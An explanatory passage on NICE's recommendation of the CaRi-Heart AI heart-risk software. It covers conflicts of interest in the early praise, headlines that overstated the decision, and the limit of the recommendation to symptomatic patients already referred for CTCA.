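Most of the first public responses came from organisations that had helped create CaRi-Heart. The Oxford research centre called it groundbreaking and said the decision "paves the way" for use across England. The British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) presented it as an AI that predicts heart attack risk up to a decade ahead. NICE's provisional list of stakeholders included the foundation among the patient and carer organisations. But the foundation had funded the research and pays for Antoniades's professorship, so its views, while relevant, are not those of an uninvolved patient group.

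Faisal reports that NICE's guidance applies in England and that separate arrangements cover Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The headline of Caristo Diagnostics' announcement, *Caristo Wins NICE Backing to Uncover Hidden Heart Risk Across the UK* (2026), is therefore too broad, although the company does sell CaRi-Heart throughout the UK.

ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026) went further than the decision in another way, since NICE does not deploy technology and each trust still has to decide whether to buy CaRi-Heart. These early reports don't reliably show what cardiologists outside the project think.

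NICE does not license medical devices, and CaRi-Heart was already legally on sale in the UK. Several headlines said that it had been "approved", which could give the impression that NICE had licensed it.

The recommendation covers only people whose doctors have already sent them for a CTCA because of chest pain or suspected coronary disease, so the NHS will not use CaRi-Heart to screen the general public. A 50-year-old without symptoms does not qualify for the test, even with a strong family history of heart attacks. Screening such people would expose them to the dye and radiation of a CTCA, and most would have a much lower cardiac risk than the patients in ORFAN.

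The research on scans without dye could eventually make wider testing easier, because hospitals take such scans for other reasons. But NICE evaluated only software that analyses CTCA images, so the dye-free method would need a separate assessment.
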